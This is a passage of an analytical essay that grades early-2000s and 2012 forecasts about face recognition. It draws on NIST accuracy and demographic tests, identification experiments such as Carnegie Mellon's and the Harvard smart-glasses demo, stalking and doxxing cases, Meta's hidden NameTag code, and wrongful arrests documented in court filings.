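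Developers had tried neural networks on faces since the late 1990s, but the method took over only in the mid-2010s, when they had bigger networks and many more labelled photographs to train them on. In March 2014 the security expert Bruce Schneier reported in *Automatic Face-Recognition Software Getting Better* that DeepFace, a new system from Facebook's researchers, could tell whether two photographs showed the same person 97.25 per cent of the time, against 97.53 per cent for human beings. A reader commented below the post that the network had about 120 million adjustable connections and was trained on four million Facebook photographs of nearly 4,000 people. At the 2012 hearing Maneesha Mithal had worried that strangers could search the named pictures on Facebook, which also proved useful for training.

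Schneier forecast that facial recognition software would change video surveillance by making cameras part of an automatic process for identifying people. He was right about the direction, but an accuracy of 97.25 per cent was not yet good enough for that. The test behind the figure compared two pictures at a time, using news photographs, 77.5 per cent of which showed men. If a program wrongly matches nearly three in every hundred pairs of strangers, a search of 10,000 photographs will return a few hundred wrong people.

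NIST's tests come closer to police work, because they search very large databases and the developers never see the photographs. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, ran 127 programs on 26.6 million portraits of 12.3 million people. They also ran an exact repeat of an October 2013 test in which programs searched for mugshots among 1.6 million people. The best program from 2013 had failed to rank the right person first in 4.1 per cent of searches, while the best from June 2018 failed in 0.23 per cent. The leading developer had cut its misses by only about 30 per cent between 2010 and 2013, and Grother and colleagues attributed the sudden improvement after that to neural networks.

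Progress was slower where the software had to decide without human help. The miss rate on the repeated test fell from 9.7 to 1.6 per cent when the threshold allowed one false alarm in a thousand searches. On a harder set of 12 million people, three of the leading programs still had miss rates of 10 to 16 per cent at that setting. By 2018, at least 28 suppliers had programs more accurate than the best of 2013, but the weakest programs failed in more than half of their searches, so a police force could easily have bought a poor one.

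According to the Federation of American Scientists, misses in NIST's mugshot searches fell by a further factor of five between 2020 and 2025, to about one in 2,000 for the best program. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced that its software had ranked first in NIST's mugshot searches, the largest of them against 12 million people. The table compares the Palm Beach trial with the best programs in NIST's later tests.

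| Test | Photographs or people on file | False alarms | Missed matches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palm Beach checkpoint, 2002 | 250 | 0.4 per cent of faces captured | 53 per cent | Bowyer |
| Mugshot search, best program of October 2013 | 1.6 million | 0.1 per cent of searches | 9.7 per cent | Grother and colleagues |
| Mugshot search, best program of June 2018 | 1.6 million | 0.1 per cent of searches | 1.6 per cent | Grother and colleagues |
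| Mugshot search, best program of early 2025 | 1.6 million | 0.3 per cent of searches | 0.05 per cent | Federation of American Scientists |

The 2025 test allowed three times as many false alarms as the two before it, which makes the results in the last row look slightly better than they should. Even so, the best 2025 program raised false alarms about as often as the Palm Beach system while searching a list 6,400 times as long, and it missed roughly a thousandth as many people.

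With 1.6 million people on the watch list, a false alarm rate of 0.3 per cent on 10,000 captures would still give the airport 30 false alarms a day, so better software would not make it practical to search for everyone ever arrested. But Palm Beach had only 250 photographs. If false alarms shrink in proportion to the list, which is roughly right for programs that compare each captured face with the listed faces one by one, the airport would have one about every 200 days. This estimate assumes that travellers hurrying past a checkpoint are as easy to recognise as prisoners facing a police camera, which they aren't. Even so, the ACLU's case against the 2002 system would need new figures today.

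### Race, sex and age

Woodward's argument that software would be fairer than police officers went largely untested for years. A 2011 study described by the Federation of American Scientists found that programs developed in the West did better on white faces than on East Asian ones, while programs developed in East Asia did the reverse. The likely cause is the photographs used to train them. A network trained on few faces from one group learns less about how to tell members of that group apart, whether or not anyone programmed it to notice race.

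*Gender Shades* (2018), often cited as proof of bias in face recognition, tested programs that guess a person's sex and found that they did much worse on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. It did not test whether programs confuse one person with another. According to NIST, no study before 2019 had examined how that kind of error varied between groups in one-to-many searches.

In December 2019, NIST published tests that used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, supplied by the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. Most of the records did not give race, so NIST (2019) used country of birth instead and limited the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration. Some programs that compare two photographs falsely matched people born in East Africa at up to 100 times the baseline rate.

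The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* presents the same results more favourably. Outside Somalia, nearly all the false match rates between people from the same or different countries were below 1 per cent, and only four of the 116 programs tested on mugshots exceeded 1 per cent for any group. The association represents the companies that sell these systems, but it is right that an error rate a hundred times higher than another can still be low. However, a rate low enough to be harmless when checking one person at a door can still produce many false matches in a search of a million faces.

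The gap remains even though accuracy has improved. NIST's current tests of paired photographs use clear portraits and compare each person only with strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This test is demanding but fair, since a person whom police wrongly arrest is likely to resemble the suspect. In the results for March 2025, the Federation of American Scientists found that the most accurate program had a false match rate of about one in 50 for West African women over 65 and about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, a 358-fold difference. Averaged over the ten most accurate programs, West Africans had about 23 times the false match rate of Eastern Europeans, and women had 4.6 times the rate of men. People over 65 had about three times the rate of people aged 20 to 35.

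The federation warns that the ratio of 358 is noisy because it compares two small groups. Photographs from different countries may also differ in their cameras and lighting, and clerks may have put the wrong name on some. The chief scientist of one leading company told the federation that the gap between racial groups is about 1.5 in practice. He did not publish the tests behind that figure, so outsiders can't compare it with NIST's.

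Missed matches vary much less between groups than false matches do, and for a different reason. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that missed matches depend heavily on how the photo is taken. They are more common when a camera underexposes dark skin or isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. False matches occur even with perfect photos, because some programs give pairs of strangers higher similarity scores in one group than in another. A system normally applies one threshold to everybody, so more strangers from the higher-scoring group pass it.

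NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes a comparable test of one-to-many searches. The testers searched 858,098 visa-style portraits against 727,975 border photographs of about 350,000 people, divided by sex and by four regions of birth. Among the examples NIST picks out, one program produced about 200 times as many false alarms for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as many for West African women. With another program, no group had more than three times the rate of Eastern European women.

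The makeup of the database affected these ratios. It contained 94,115 East Asian women and 27,994 Eastern European women, so an East Asian woman had about 3.4 times as many women of her own group to be confused with. That explains only a small part of a ratio of 200. Adjusting for group size increases the West African disparity, because the database held only 10,675 West African women. If false alarms come mainly from a person's own group, each comparison was about 50 times as likely to go wrong for a West African woman as for an Eastern European one.

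The gap doesn't appear to be a permanent feature of the technology, since one program kept it to three and some suppliers have reduced theirs. The Federation of American Scientists compared successive versions from eight companies and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One had narrowed the differences by region, sex and age, while SenseTime's had widened. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, a 2026 article in a trade publication, describes the differences among the top-ranked programs as very low. That is true of some programs, but the federation's averages for the ten most accurate show that a police force can't assume an accurate program has small differences between groups.

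### Good pictures and bad ones

Most of these figures come from photographs taken with the subject standing still and facing the camera. NIST (2020) attributes its low error rates to "mostly excellent" mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Modest changes in the picture make a large difference. Travellers at a kiosk are also trying to be recognised, yet the Federation of American Scientists reports that the best mugshot program missed about one match in 30 when comparing kiosk pictures with visa photographs, compared with one in 500 for two mugshots.

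To measure errors by race or sex on surveillance images, such as a shop camera's picture of a thief, testers would need a large set of these images with each person's identity and background on record. According to the federation, no such collection exists. It cites some evidence that the gaps between groups widen as the pictures get harder to match. Tech Policy Press' *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores* adds that testing on clear, static images gives buyers an easy way to compare programs but doesn't show how well any of them will work on bad footage.

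A NIST false match rate measures how often images of different people score above a threshold, so it has little bearing on police searches that run without one. Those searches return a list of candidates, and the result depends heavily on the person who reviews it. Grother and colleagues did not include human reviewers in their tests, but they noted that reviewers make many mistakes and do worse with poor images.

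Facial recognition software can produce false matches even when it has a confidence threshold. When the ACLU tried Amazon's service on members of Congress, it falsely matched 28 of them, disproportionately people of colour, with mugshots of other people. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default threshold of 80 per cent, when police should use 99. The ACLU replied that a system was dangerous if it was inaccurate at its default setting and came with too little guidance on its use.

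NIST explains that a similarity score, even when it is given as a percentage, can't be read as the chance that two pictures show the same person, and each developer chooses its own scale. In the case that Biometric Update describes, Florida police fed "grainy" surveillance pictures into a system running Idemia's software, and it returned Robert Dillon, who was innocent, with a similarity score of 93 per cent. Idemia's first place in 2026 doesn't show how accurate the Florida program was when police ran that search, since forces don't always update the software they have bought. In slides on one supplier's improvement between 2017 and 2026, Patrick Grother lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk.

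### Marks for forecasts 6 to 9

Woodward's forecast that machine matching would be free of racial prejudice (forecast 9) is wrong. He offered the software as a cure for police stopping too many innocent African American men, but tests since 2019 have found that many programs falsely match people born in West and East Africa far more often than people born in Eastern Europe. Leaving skin colour out of the measurements, which he expected to prevent bias, does not make error rates equal across groups. He was right that a program has no hostility towards anyone, and it could still be less biased than a police officer, since people also recognise faces of their own race more accurately.

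His other reassurance was that false matches would grow rarer and that officers would catch those that remained (forecast 8). The first part proved correct, by a wider margin than he could have expected in 2001. NIST's headline figures are for missed matches, but the two kinds of error trade off against each other, so an operator with a better program can keep the same share of true matches and accept far fewer false ones. Laboratory tests can't measure whether operators have used the improvement this way or to work with longer lists and worse pictures, or whether officers catch the remaining false matches.

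Senator Sessions was partly right to doubt face recognition (forecast 7). He said it would need many years to compete with fingerprints because the police had so few faces on file. That reason was weak at the time, since the FBI was already searching millions of mugshots, and the company Clearview now claims to have more than 70 billion images from the internet. His conclusion has held up better. New York's police treat a face match as a lead that cannot justify an arrest by itself, whereas a fingerprint can be evidence in court. Fingerprints can also distinguish identical twins, but in 2018 Grother and colleagues tested five leading face recognition programs and found that none could.

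The claim that the technology didn't work (forecast 6) is partly borne out. It was true of the systems of 2002, as the Palm Beach trial confirmed within months. It was also good advice to other cities for at least a decade, because a city that believed the sales talk and bought street cameras would have had to wait until the mid-2010s for software that could make much use of them. But Stanley and Steinhardt didn't suggest that this might change, and an ACLU press release of the time said simply that "the technology doesn't work". As a forecast, the claim failed once neural networks arrived, at least for clear pictures.

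Bowyer made a better forecast than the ACLU in 2004, when he acknowledged that the software might fail at the time but succeed later. He had less reason than the ACLU to prefer one answer, and he had noticed the systems improving in the government's vendor tests. The ACLU could have used the same tests to tell cities what error rate, on what kind of picture, would make the cameras worth reconsidering.

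## Identifying strangers: experiments and reported cases of stalking and doxxing

A detective can search police mugshots to identify someone in a surveillance picture, but a man who has photographed a woman in a bar can't. Brian Martin of MorphoTrust therefore asked senators at a 2012 hearing what database the man would use. Alessandro Acquisti, who testified at the same hearing, had already identified a source, the pictures that people had put online themselves.

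### Three experiments at Carnegie Mellon

In 2011 Acquisti, Gross and Stutzman tried to identify people using commercial face recognition software and publicly available photographs. *Face Recognition and Privacy in the Age of Augmented Reality* (2014) gives the full account of their three experiments.

The researchers began with a dating site whose members use pseudonyms. They chose one North American city and, without logging in to Facebook, used a search engine to collect the names and main photographs from 277,978 Facebook profiles that seemed to belong to people there. The PittPatt software found about 111,000 faces in those photographs and compared them with the faces of 4,959 of the dating site's members in the same city. It made more than 500 million comparisons in about 15 hours, which the team estimated would take one person almost two million hours by eye.

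The members had not given their names, so the researchers could not check matches against real identities. Instead, they took the most similar Facebook face for each dating profile and had at least five people judge whether the two pictures showed the same person. For 369 of the 5,818 members in the city, or 6.3 per cent, at least two thirds of the judges thought a match definite or likely. For 610, or 10.5 per cent, a simple majority did, and the researchers concluded from this that the method could identify about one member in ten.

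The lower figure is safer because the judges saw only the closest of 111,000 faces, and among so many people the closest stranger can look very much like the person in the picture. The judges also agreed only moderately, scoring 0.40 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But the study also missed people because it had only one picture per Facebook profile, ignored the second and third most similar faces, and could not find anyone who wasn't on Facebook.

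For the second experiment, the team recruited 93 passers-by, nearly all of them students, in the foyer of a college building. Each sat at a laptop whose webcam took three pictures, one from the front and two with the head slightly turned. While the volunteers filled in a survey, PittPatt compared their faces with about 350,000 from the college's Facebook network, which took about three seconds of computing per person. For 31 per cent of the volunteers, three graders all agreed that the ten best matches included a picture of the right person.

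Senator Franken told the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee that Acquisti had identified "one out of three students walking across a campus". The students had actually stopped walking, sat down and faced the camera in good light, and the software searched only their own college's network. So the experiment answered Martin's question about the database for at least one campus, but it didn't address his other objection, that the bar would be dark and the woman wouldn't be looking at the camera.

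The survey showed that the volunteers had little control over their own pictures. Almost half believed they had hidden their main profile photograph from strangers, although Facebook had made all such photographs public in 2009. One man told the researchers that his privacy settings would stop them from identifying him, but the software found him in a picture on a friend's profile.

The third experiment tested what else could be learned about a person from their face. Seven months later the researchers wrote to the 29 people they had correctly identified, and 18 replied. The researchers had guessed five interests for each person from the Facebook profiles, and about three quarters of the guesses were right. They also used date and place of birth to predict the first five digits of each person's Social Security number, which American banks and employers use to establish identity. They got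 these digits right for three of the 18 people within two attempts and for five within four. Two random guesses would have had a 0.0028 per cent chance of success.

The sample was only 18 people, so the true success rate with four attempts could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 50 per cent. The software had already identified all 18. If they were typical, the whole process of getting from a face to five digits would work for about 9 per cent of the people who sat down at the laptop (31 per cent were identified, and the digits were correctly predicted for 28 per cent of those). That is a poor way to steal a particular person's identity, but a thief who doesn't mind whose identity he steals could run it on thousands of faces.

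The team also built a phone app to show that the steps could run in real time. The app took a picture, found the most similar Facebook face and looked up the name in people-search services, American websites that sell addresses and other personal details. The lookup matters most for Mithal's forecast, because a face search finds a name, while the address comes from a trade in personal records that was already well established.

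Acquisti and colleagues expected more false matches as the database grew, and thought frontal pictures would be harder to take in the street. But they expected these problems to ease. By 2014 a rented computer could do the dating-site comparison in under half an hour, and they suggested that researchers might no longer need people to pose once cheap cameras were built into glasses.

### The Harvard glasses

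In 2024 two Harvard engineering students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built such a system, I-XRAY, in four days. The Star's *Two students created face recognition glasses. It wasn’t hard* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report, explains how it worked. Ray-Ban glasses with a built-in camera, made with Meta, streamed video to Instagram. Software picked out the faces and sent them to PimEyes, a search engine that finds web pages where a face appears. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, read those pages and suggested a name and occupation. It then looked up the name on a people-search site to get a home address, a phone number and the names of relatives.

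The students tried it on Kashif Hoda, who was waiting for a train near Harvard Square. Nguyen asked him for directions, then came back a few minutes later and said he had read Hoda's work on Muslims in India. Hoda, a former journalist, was shocked and posted on social media about the strange encounter. He found out what had happened a month later, when a friend saw him in the students' video. He hadn't noticed the small white light that shows the glasses are recording.

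Identification took about a minute and a half per person and worked on about a third of the people the students tried, though the video makes it look instant and reliable. The captions also got Hoda's name wrong. The students did not publish how many people they tested or how often the system named the wrong person, so their "third" is much less precise than Acquisti's 31 per cent. Their result is still more impressive, because they filmed people in public and searched much of the open web, while Acquisti's volunteers posed for a webcam and the software had to search only one college's pictures.

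A demonstration like this proves that something is possible and gives an upper limit on the time and skill it takes. Two undergraduates with no special access did it in less than a week, so any stalker with similar skills could have done the same. A stalker without those skills could still have entered the picture and the name into the two websites by hand. But the demonstration doesn't show how many people do this. The students never released their code, according to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*. Harvard Library Innovation Lab describes the guide they published instead, which explains how to remove oneself from the databases they had used.

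People who count incidents can easily miss the distinction between demonstrations and real abuse. OECD's *Harvard Students Demonstrate Privacy Risks of AI-Powered Smart Glasses* (2024), an entry in a database of harms involving AI, classifies the project as an actual deployment that led to doxxing, the publication of someone's identifying details against their will. This classification has some merit because the students identified Hoda without asking, although he later said he would have agreed. But if every demonstration counts as a case of the harm it warns about, the number of recorded cases will rise when campaigners run more demonstrations, even if stalking does not increase.

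### Cases reported since 2016

The public in Russia had a face search engine long before the Harvard students built their glasses. FindFace, launched early in 2016 by a small Moscow company called NTechLab, compared any photograph with profile pictures on VKontakte, the country's largest social network. In May 2016, the Guardian reported that FindFace had attracted half a million users and nearly three million searches in two months, and that it found the right person about 70 per cent of the time. One of its founders suggested using it to find attractive strangers and send them messages.

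In April, users of the Russian message board Dvach had already used FindFace to identify women from pictures in pornographic films and escort advertisements. They published the women's real profiles and wrote to their relatives and friends, according to a report at the time by Global Voices, an organisation that covers online media. Like the dating-site users in Acquisti's experiment, these women had used pseudonyms to protect themselves. Their attackers had probably never been in the same room as them, so the difficulty of photographing someone in a badly lit bar did not apply.

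The first private users in the United States were rich. Clearview AI, a start-up that had copied billions of photographs from Facebook, YouTube and other websites, gave its app to investors and their friends before it became known as a supplier to the police. Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported in March 2020 that the supermarket owner John Catsimatidis had seen his daughter in a New York restaurant with a man he didn't know. He had a waiter photograph the man, and the app identified the man as a venture capitalist from San Francisco. This is almost exactly Mithal's scenario, except that the person identifying the stranger was an anxious father. Clearview later stopped selling to most private customers under legal pressure.

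PimEyes offered the same ability to anyone who paid about $30 a month. When Hill tested it in 2022 on a dozen consenting colleagues, it found pictures of every one of them, including some they had never seen. That November, the British campaign group Big Brother Watch complained to the data protection regulator that the service enabled stalking. PimEyes says people should search only for themselves. It cut off the Harvard students for breaking that rule, but they had shown what they were doing in a viral video, which a man looking for his former girlfriend would not do.

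The complaint is persuasive about the risk of stalking but is weaker evidence that stalking happened, because it rests mainly on how the service works. Doxxing is easier to document than stalking because doxxers publish the result, while stalkers hide their methods. That probably explains why the best-documented cases involve an audience. In 2023, for example, 404 Media reported on a TikTok account that entertained its followers by using face search to name ordinary people who had appeared in other people's videos.

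Businesses have also used face recognition against their opponents. In late 2022 Kelly Conlon, a lawyer from New Jersey, took her daughter's Girl Scout troop to a Christmas show at Radio City Music Hall in New York, and security guards turned her away after cameras recognised her. Her firm was suing a restaurant that belonged to the venue's owner, the company behind Madison Square Garden. Conlon wasn't working on the case, but the company had banned every lawyer at about 90 firms that were in litigation with it, taking their pictures from the firms' websites. None of the ten forecasts mentions a company punishing its opponents like this. Woodward came nearest, noting that a private firm could track people without breaking privacy law.

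Political groups had adopted the method by 2025. The Associated Press described a woman at a rally against Israel in New York that January whose mask and headscarf left only her eyes visible. Within days her uncovered face, her name and her employer were circulating online. A software engineer had built a tool to identify masked protesters like her, and one pro-Israel group said it was passing protesters' names to the government, hoping to have them deported. Woodward and Franken had feared that the state would identify protesters, but here private citizens identified them.

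Opponents of the government have used the same tools to identify its officers, a possibility Franken did not consider. In August 2025 the activist Dominick Skinner told Politico that his volunteers had named at least 20 masked immigration officers. They used AI to fill in the hidden part of each face, then ran the completed picture through a face search engine. Supporters see this as holding officials to account, while the Department of Homeland Security says it endangers officers and their families.

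When AI removes a mask from a photo, it invents the hidden part of the face. In January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people used AI to remove the officer's mask from video stills and circulated the results with the name Steve Grove. That was not the officer's name, but it was the name of a gun-shop owner in Missouri and of the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune, and both had to deal with the consequences.

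Crowds were misidentifying people before face search engines became common, so the software is not to blame for all such mistakes. After the far-right march in Charlottesville in 2017, internet users wrongly identified one of the marchers by eye as Kyle Quinn, an engineering professor who had been in Arkansas at the time. He and his wife left their home for a night. Face search engines let one person with no local knowledge make such identifications alone, and they probably make a wrong name more convincing.

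### People with official access

Stanley and Steinhardt had based their argument on Michigan officers' misuse of an ordinary police database, and such misuse has continued on a large scale. In 2016 the Associated Press, using records from state agencies and big-city forces, found that police employees had been fired, been suspended or resigned after misusing databases in more than 325 cases over three years. About 250 other cases led to lighter penalties. The targets included former partners, neighbours and journalists.

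Fewer cases involve face recognition. One comes from Moscow, where the city had connected its street cameras to a face recognition system. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer for the digital rights group Roskomsvoboda, tested the system by answering an advertisement and sending the seller her own photograph and about 16,000 roubles (then roughly $200). She received a list of places where the cameras had recorded someone resembling her. The seller had no way of knowing that this was a test, and would presumably have sold the same list to someone stalking her. Investigators later opened a criminal case against police officers.

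In 2024, an audit in Evansville, Indiana, found that a police officer had run far more Clearview searches than his work could explain. Many used pictures from social media, and he had entered them under real case numbers. He resigned. The police chief said the searches were for personal use, which could mean curiosity or something much worse.

The case also shows how easily such searches escape notice. The department required a case number for every search, the sort of rule Woodward had recommended, but the officer simply supplied one. He was caught because he searched too often. An officer who looked up one woman once, under a plausible number, would probably not have been caught.

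Clearview's staff also had access. While Hill was investigating the company for her first article, in January 2020, she asked several officers to search for her face. Soon afterwards, company representatives called the officers to ask whether they were talking to the media. Stanley and Steinhardt expected the police to misuse the technology but did not consider that a private supplier might monitor which faces they searched for.

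### Surveys of stalking

None of the main stalking surveys has included a question about face search, so they cannot show how often it plays a part in stalking. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics estimated that 3.4 million Americans aged 16 or over were victims of stalking in 2019. Its interviewers asked about unwanted calls and messages, following, monitoring through social media, and tracking devices or apps. They did not ask whether the stalker had used face search, and few victims would have known.

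In the bureau's 2006 survey, about seven in ten victims knew their stalker, often as a former partner, and about one in ten said it was a stranger. The rest couldn't identify the person. A man stalking his former wife doesn't need software to identify her, because he already knows her name, and usually her workplace, her car and her mother's address.

If strangers were still responsible for about a tenth of cases in 2019, they would have had some 340,000 victims. If one in a hundred of those stalkers had used a face search, there would have been 3,400 such cases that year, and if one in ten thousand had, there would have been 34. Nothing in the public record rules out either figure. Both are small compared with the total, although 3,400 cases would still be a serious problem.

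Counting only cases involving strangers may also give too low a figure. A woman who has left a violent man may move to another city, change her name and close her accounts, but he may still have hundreds of pictures of her. If her new employer puts a staff photograph online, he could find it with a face search when a search for her old name would miss it. Face search may matter most for a small group of victims who are in the greatest danger and have done the most to hide.

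Strangers can also use photographs to find people without face recognition. In 2019 a Japanese man found a pop singer's home by studying the reflection of a railway station in her eyes in a selfie and matching it with Google Street View images. He then attacked her. Without face search engines, some of their users would give up, while others would use methods like his.

### Why small firms built it

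The tools that let strangers identify people came from three little-known companies, NTechLab, PimEyes and Clearview, rather than from Facebook. In 2012 Facebook had looked like the company to worry about, and Franken said it might have created the world's largest privately held database of face templates.

The large companies had the means to identify strangers, and they had bought much of the competition. According to Welinder, Google bought PittPatt, which made the software used in Acquisti's experiments, and Facebook bought Face.com, whose phone app named a user's Facebook friends when the user pointed the camera at them. Facebook closed the app. Each purchase took a product off the market, but researchers were publishing the underlying method in academic papers.

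The photographs were just as hard to control. When Martin asked about the database, he assumed that whoever had the pictures could refuse to share them. Rob Sherman was right that Facebook's own software could not identify strangers, but Facebook also showed its users' names and main photographs to everybody. According to Hill, Clearview needed one engineer to write a program that collected pictures from websites, and another to build a face recognition program from published research. Clearview copied the pictures even though the websites' terms of service forbade it.

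In 2015 NTechLab, a small firm, outscored Google in a face recognition contest run by the University of Washington. The neural networks that made this possible needed training photographs and computing power but no longer required a large research department.

The companies also had different things to lose. Google and Facebook could have offered a way to identify strangers but chose not to, partly because they had advertisers, regulators and billions of users to think about. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $650 million over software that only suggested names for people in users' photographs. A start-up with few assets and no reputation had much less to fear from a lawsuit, and the controversy could bring it customers.

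Some early warnings anticipated this. Acquisti and colleagues predicted that large companies with named photographs might sell identification to governments and shops, or that searching for a face might become as ordinary as searching for a name. The second prediction describes PimEyes fairly well. Chayka (2014), in *Biometric Surveillance Means Someone Is Always Watching*, reported that Franken wrote in February 2014 to the makers of NameTag, the app that had alarmed Joseph Atick, asking them to delay it. NameTag's makers promised to let users identify an attractive stranger across a bar. In the same article, less than two years before FindFace appeared, Paul Schuepp, whose company sold face recognition software, said "We're not that perfect yet" and that only a naive layman thought the technology could catch anyone anywhere.

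### Meta's NameTag

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since partly built what the senators feared. WIRED's *Meta Silently Added Face-Recognition Code for Its Smart Glasses*, published in June 2026, revealed that an app needed for key features of the glasses contained an unfinished face recognition system. People had downloaded the app more than 50 million times. Meta internally called the system NameTag, the same name as the 2014 start-up.

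The system turned each face the glasses saw into a template of 2,048 numbers and compared it with templates stored on the user's phone. If it found a match, it would alert the wearer. Researchers at the digital rights group EFF examined the app and confirmed that it contained the code, though users could not switch the system on. Another researcher added a face to the database by hand, and the system recognised that person. WIRED reported that it also cropped and stored faces it could not identify.

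Meta removed nearly all of the code a day after the article appeared. Its spokesman had said that the feature "does not exist", which was true only in that no customer could use it. *Meta Is Wrong to Try to Sneak Into Privacy Intrusion* (Lee, 2026) quotes a company memo that proposed a launch in a "dynamic political environment", when Meta expected civil society groups to be occupied with other issues.

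In July Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that the company was still considering face identification. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*, reports his argument that blind people ask for this more than anything else, because they want to know who is in the room. Veterans with brain injuries had told the company that they struggle to remember whom they are talking to. Bosworth said that neither group wanted a central database of faces, only help recognizing people they already knew.

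This is a good argument, and a system that recognised only the wearer's friends, with their consent, would not help a stalker identify a stranger. It would resemble the Facebook feature that Sherman defended in 2012. It is unclear whether NameTag would have worked that way, because Meta would not say where the stored faces would come from or whether people could opt out. Next Reality's *Meta Smart Glasses Facial Recognition* notes that the company has announced no launch date. As far as the public knows, glasses that name strangers still exist only as a student project, but anyone who pays can use the search engine that project relied on.

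### Marks for forecasts 1 and 2

| Question | Forecast 1: people with official access will use it to stalk or intimidate | Forecast 2: a stranger with a phone will be able to get your name and address |
|---|---|---|
| What harm? | Personal searches and the sale of someone's movements; stalking itself not shown | Lost anonymity and harassment, as forecast; physical danger likely but hard to document |
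| Done by whom? | Police officers, as forecast, and also a supplier's staff | Members of the public, as forecast, often acting as a group |
| By what mechanism? | Private use of an official system, as forecast | Searches of named photographs from the internet, as forecast, with addresses from people-search sites |
| When? | No date given; the cases here date from 2020 onwards | "Not far" in 2012; in Russia, less than four years |
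| On what scale? | Unknown | Unknown; millions of searches, but no count of harmful ones |

Forecast 1 was partly right. Stanley and Steinhardt correctly predicted that police officers would misuse face recognition and how they would get access to it, and the Moscow sale is close to what they feared. But they also predicted stalking and threats, which the Evansville case doesn't confirm because the officer's motives never became public. Past misuse of ordinary police databases suggests that stalking with face recognition has happened or will happen, but Stanley and Steinhardt already made that argument in 2002, so it can't also count as evidence that they were right.

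Forecast 2 proved correct. Mithal predicted that the ability to identify strangers would arrive soon, and FindFace offered most of it to Russians by 2016. The Harvard students got all the way from a face to a home address, though only for about a third of the people they tried. Martin had not expected anyone to identify passers-by among hundreds of millions of faces so soon. VKontakte had more than 200 million accounts when FindFace began searching it, so he was far off, even allowing for the many searches that failed. He was right to ask about the database, but he did not expect a company with a handful of employees to be able to search one that large.

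## Wrongful arrests in court files and police records

Woodward expected officers to catch face recognition software's mistakes. The best evidence on whether they do comes from complaints and lawsuits by people whom police wrongly arrested, because their lawyers can obtain warrant applications, emails and lineup records that police would otherwise keep private. Lawyers choose what to stress, and most of these cases never reach trial. But prosecutors had already dropped the charges in nearly all of them, so the remaining dispute is mainly about who was at fault.

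### From a bank camera to a jail in Oklahoma

In December 2019 and January 2020, someone impersonated account holders at bank branches in three Maryland counties and withdrew thousands of dollars. Kimberlee Williams, who had never been to Maryland, was in Oklahoma celebrating Christmas and a daughter's birthday. About eighteen months later, she was in jail for the thefts. Her account comes from the ACLU's *Kimberlee Williams Wrongful Arrest* and an article by two ACLU staff members, Yu and Wessler.

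An investigator at the bank took a picture of the thief from security footage and sent it to Crimedex, a mailing list for police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran the picture through face recognition software and sent back Williams's name and photograph. The investigator told Montgomery County police that "facial recognition software" had identified her, but did not say who had run the search or how. The detectives had no way to judge how reliable the search was, or to find out how many other faces it had returned.

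The other two counties learned even less. The investigator told them that the thief was "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation, which made a stranger's search result look like another police force's suspicion.

Detectives in all three counties compared photographs of Williams with photographs of the thief and thought they looked similar. As far as the ACLU can tell, they did nothing else to confirm the match. One of the thefts involved a cheque made out to a name unconnected to the accounts, and nobody looked into it. Williams's social media posts were tagged with locations in Oklahoma. The police did not tell the court about the face search when they applied for arrest warrants.

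That omission matters because a judge who reads that a detective recognises the woman in a picture will assume the detective had some separate reason to be looking at a woman 1,300 miles away. Here the only reason was that she resembled the thief, so the detectives' opinion that she did added no further evidence.

On 23 June 2021 Williams and one of her daughters went to deliver food to a military base in Lawton, Oklahoma. Guards at the gate ran a routine identity check, found the warrants and detained her. She spent six months in jail, first in Oklahoma and then in two Maryland counties, until prosecutors dropped the last of the charges in December. The jail released her without a phone or money, and she had to borrow a phone to call her family. She had also lost her job.

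### Lineups built around a lookalike

In more than half of the known cases, police also showed a witness a photo lineup before the arrest, with the suspect's picture among those of people known to be innocent, called fillers. ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), filed in the case of the Florida crabber Robert Dillon, gives the clearest explanation of why this step so often fails.

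Detectives might suspect a man because a neighbour saw his van outside a burgled house. If he is innocent, he will look like the burglar only by coincidence, so a witness who picks him out of a lineup gives the police new evidence. But if they suspect him because a search of millions of photographs returned his face as one of the closest to the burglar's, he will look like the burglar whether or not he is guilty. The detectives then choose lineup fillers who look roughly like him, so the fillers will usually look less like the burglar than he does. If a witness with an imperfect memory picks the closest face, an innocent van owner in a lineup of six has about a one in six chance of being picked, while an innocent man found by the search is almost certain to be picked.

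The McDonald's employee who picked Dillon had not seen the crime, an attempt to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. The search covered a state system, run by the Pinellas County sheriff, that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. The investigating officer had other evidence suggesting that Dillon was not the culprit. An employee had described the culprit as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and number plate cameras had not recorded his vehicles in the area around the time of the crime. According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of the warrant application.

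Jalil Richardson's arrest is harder to blame on careless police work. In April 2025 a man in Jacksonville discovered that he had bought a stolen car from someone he met in a supermarket car park. Police ran an image from the shop's cameras through facial recognition software, which returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85 per cent. The buyer and his brother then picked Richardson out of a lineup at separate times. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office told Action News Jax that both men had spent about half an hour with the seller, and it rejected the idea that the software had decided the arrest.

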